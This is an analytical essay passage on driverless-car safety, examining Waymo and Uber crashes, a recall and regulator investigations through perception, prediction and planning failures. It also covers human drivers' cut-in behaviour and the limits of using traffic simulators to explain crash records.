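Head-on crashes leave the least time to react. Waymo's count of 9 is not significantly different from the benchmark of 13. It is higher than the half of that benchmark that an average driver would have through no fault of their own, but the numbers are very small. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a recent collision in Los Angeles. On 26 July 2026, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and struck the front left of a Waymo taxi, whose two passengers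 reported injuries. Waymo's report to NHTSA, as summarised in that article, does not suggest a fault in its car. Whether an alert driver could have avoided the collision depends on how far away the other car was when it crossed the line. If both cars were doing 30 mph and the other car crossed 25 m ahead, they would have met in less than a second.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

Engineers usually divide driving into perception (detecting and identifying what is there), prediction (working out where it will go) and planning (choosing what to do). A failure in any of the three can cause the same collision, so crash counts don't show why a car failed.

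On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the car was travelling at 45 mph and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. The board found that these changes left the system unable to predict her path correctly (quoted in Streetsblog USA). It also found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (reported in Fortune, 2019).

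Perception therefore failed in part, because the car detected the pedestrian but didn't recognise her as one. Prediction failed because the system didn't predict that she would continue into the car's lane. Planning failed as well. The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 21 m from her, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. Uber relied instead on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² over those 21 m would have removed most of the car's speed, but would not quite have stopped it.

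A competent driver would probably have avoided the crash. At 45 mph, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 49 m to stop. The car was roughly 100 m away when it first detected her. Allowing for the car's gradual slowing, a driver who noticed her 2.5 seconds before impact could still have stopped. It was dark, but the road had street lighting.

This failure came from the system's design, and there is no evidence that a simulator caused it. But leaving jaywalkers out of a design has much the same effect as giving them zero probability in a simulation.

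### The pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

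Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a prediction error. The software could misjudge where a towed vehicle would go if its rear wheels were turned and it didn't follow directly behind the tow truck. The report mentions no failure to detect the pickup. Planning may have worked as intended, since there is less reason to brake for an obstacle that is predicted to leave the lane. People understand that a towed vehicle goes where the truck pulls it, even if its wheels point another way. The pickup was also visible ahead and moving in the same direction, so a competent driver would almost certainly have avoided it.

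The second collision is more worrying because it shows two cars with the same software failing in the same way. But shared software also let the company update all 444 affected vehicles within about a month of the crashes.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries.

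Waymo says that its car detected the girl as soon as she emerged, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). Defant reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before impact. If both statements are correct, perception and emergency braking worked. The car could not predict the path of a child it hadn't yet seen, but it could have allowed for the possibility of one appearing. The remaining planning question is whether 17 mph was too fast for the place. NHTSA opened an investigation into this question in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), noting that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby.

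A small difference in speed would have mattered. Under constant braking, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would therefore have stopped just short of the girl. The school zone, which had a 15 mph limit, ended about 12 m before the place where the car hit her.

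To stop in time, a human driver would have had to approach even more slowly, at about 8 mph or less, assuming a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². At that braking rate, the car took 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A human driver going 17 mph would have covered 5.7 m before starting to brake, and would probably have hit the girl at close to full speed. This supports Waymo's claim, based on its own simulation, that a human driver would have hit her harder. Some careful drivers would slow to 8 mph beside a school at drop-off time, but many would not, so whether a human driver would have avoided hitting her depends on how careful we assume that driver to be. NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account in March.

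### Drivers who cut in closer

Even a simulator that reproduced today's traffic perfectly could become inaccurate as driverless cars spread, because people may treat them differently from other cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for such a difference in Waymo's published recordings. They found that drivers cut in front of the Waymo car 706 times and in front of other vehicles in the same scenes 3,172 times. The median gap was 7.6 m for the Waymo car and 9.6 m for the other vehicles. The difference remained when they compared only cut-ins at similar speeds.

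Drivers may be taking advantage of a car that they know will give way, or they may trust its braking. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* cites a game-theoretic argument that if a car always yields, the best choice for everyone around it is to take the gap. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* adds some experimental support. The 18 drivers it tested in the Netherlands accepted smaller gaps when a car posing as automated approached than when an ordinary car did.

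Whether the closer cut-ins are more dangerous is less clear. The typical driver who cut in front of the Waymo car was going about 7 km/h faster than it, so the gap would have grown unless that driver then braked. Cut-ins with a gap below 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo car than in front of other vehicles (9% compared with 14%). The measurements also differ in quality, because the Waymo car measures its own position precisely but has to estimate the gap between two other vehicles up to 75 m away.

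For a simulator, these details matter more than the median. In the earlier cut-in example, shortening every gap by 2 m would raise the number of crashes by about two-thirds. But in Waymo's recordings the typical gap shrank while the share of very small gaps fell, so a developer who shortened every gap equally could put too many very small gaps into the test traffic.

Alhuraish and colleagues warn that simulators such as SUMO take their gaps from studies of how human drivers behave around each other, and so underestimate how often and how closely people cut in front of a driverless car. Newer recordings don't automatically solve this, because only 18% of the cut-ins in the study were in front of the Waymo car. A learned traffic model that treats all vehicles alike would therefore mostly learn how people behave around other human drivers. To learn how they behave around a driverless car, the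 model would need an input showing which vehicle is driverless, and drivers would need to be able to recognise that vehicle on the road.

The behaviour may also keep changing as people get used to driverless cars. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) notes that simulation studies usually give human drivers fixed parameters, and distinguishes two possible causes of change. Drivers may adopt new habits, or they may keep their old habits while following different vehicles. If only the vehicles change, an older traffic model would still work once the developer added them, but new habits would require new recordings.

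### Tracing a crash back to a simulator

A crash on the road doesn't prove that the developer's simulator lacked the behaviour involved. Waymo's software may have mishandled the towed pickup because no simulated vehicle ever moved like that, because the training data contained too few examples, or because of an ordinary programming error. Waymo's recall report lists the cause as "not reported". Driverless-car companies don't disclose enough about how they train their policies for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

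A good crash record is equally hard to attribute to good simulated traffic. The record depends on the whole service, including its sensors, its choice of where to operate, any safeguards that can override a learned policy, and the remote staff who can advise a car. Waymo also has hundreds of millions of miles of its own driving to learn from. None of the self-play policies described earlier has a comparable record on public roads, so Waymo's results can't show how Gigaflow's policy, for example, would perform there.

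A low average crash rate can also hide a behaviour that a driverless car fails to handle every time. Suppose some odd behaviour occurs once in 10 million miles and always leads to an injury crash. Over 271 million miles, it would cause about 27 injury crashes. All of them could be among the 182 that Waymo had, and its injury rate would still be 82% below the human benchmark. If the behaviour occurred once in 100 million miles, it would cause about three crashes, and nobody might notice that they had a common cause.

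Waymo's driverless cars perform well on average but have had a specific weakness with stopped school buses, although in this case the driverless cars were the ones behaving erratically. US law requires drivers to stop for a bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. Because the cars had reacted to the bus, the fault was more likely in planning than in perception. Waymo said it had finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, another of its cars passed a bus in Austin while students were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

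In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles (reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the known incidents happened after the correction. That could partly reflect a growing fleet and closer attention from schools, but it shows that the problem persisted. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions with people or vehicles in these incidents, so none would have appeared in the company's crash rates.
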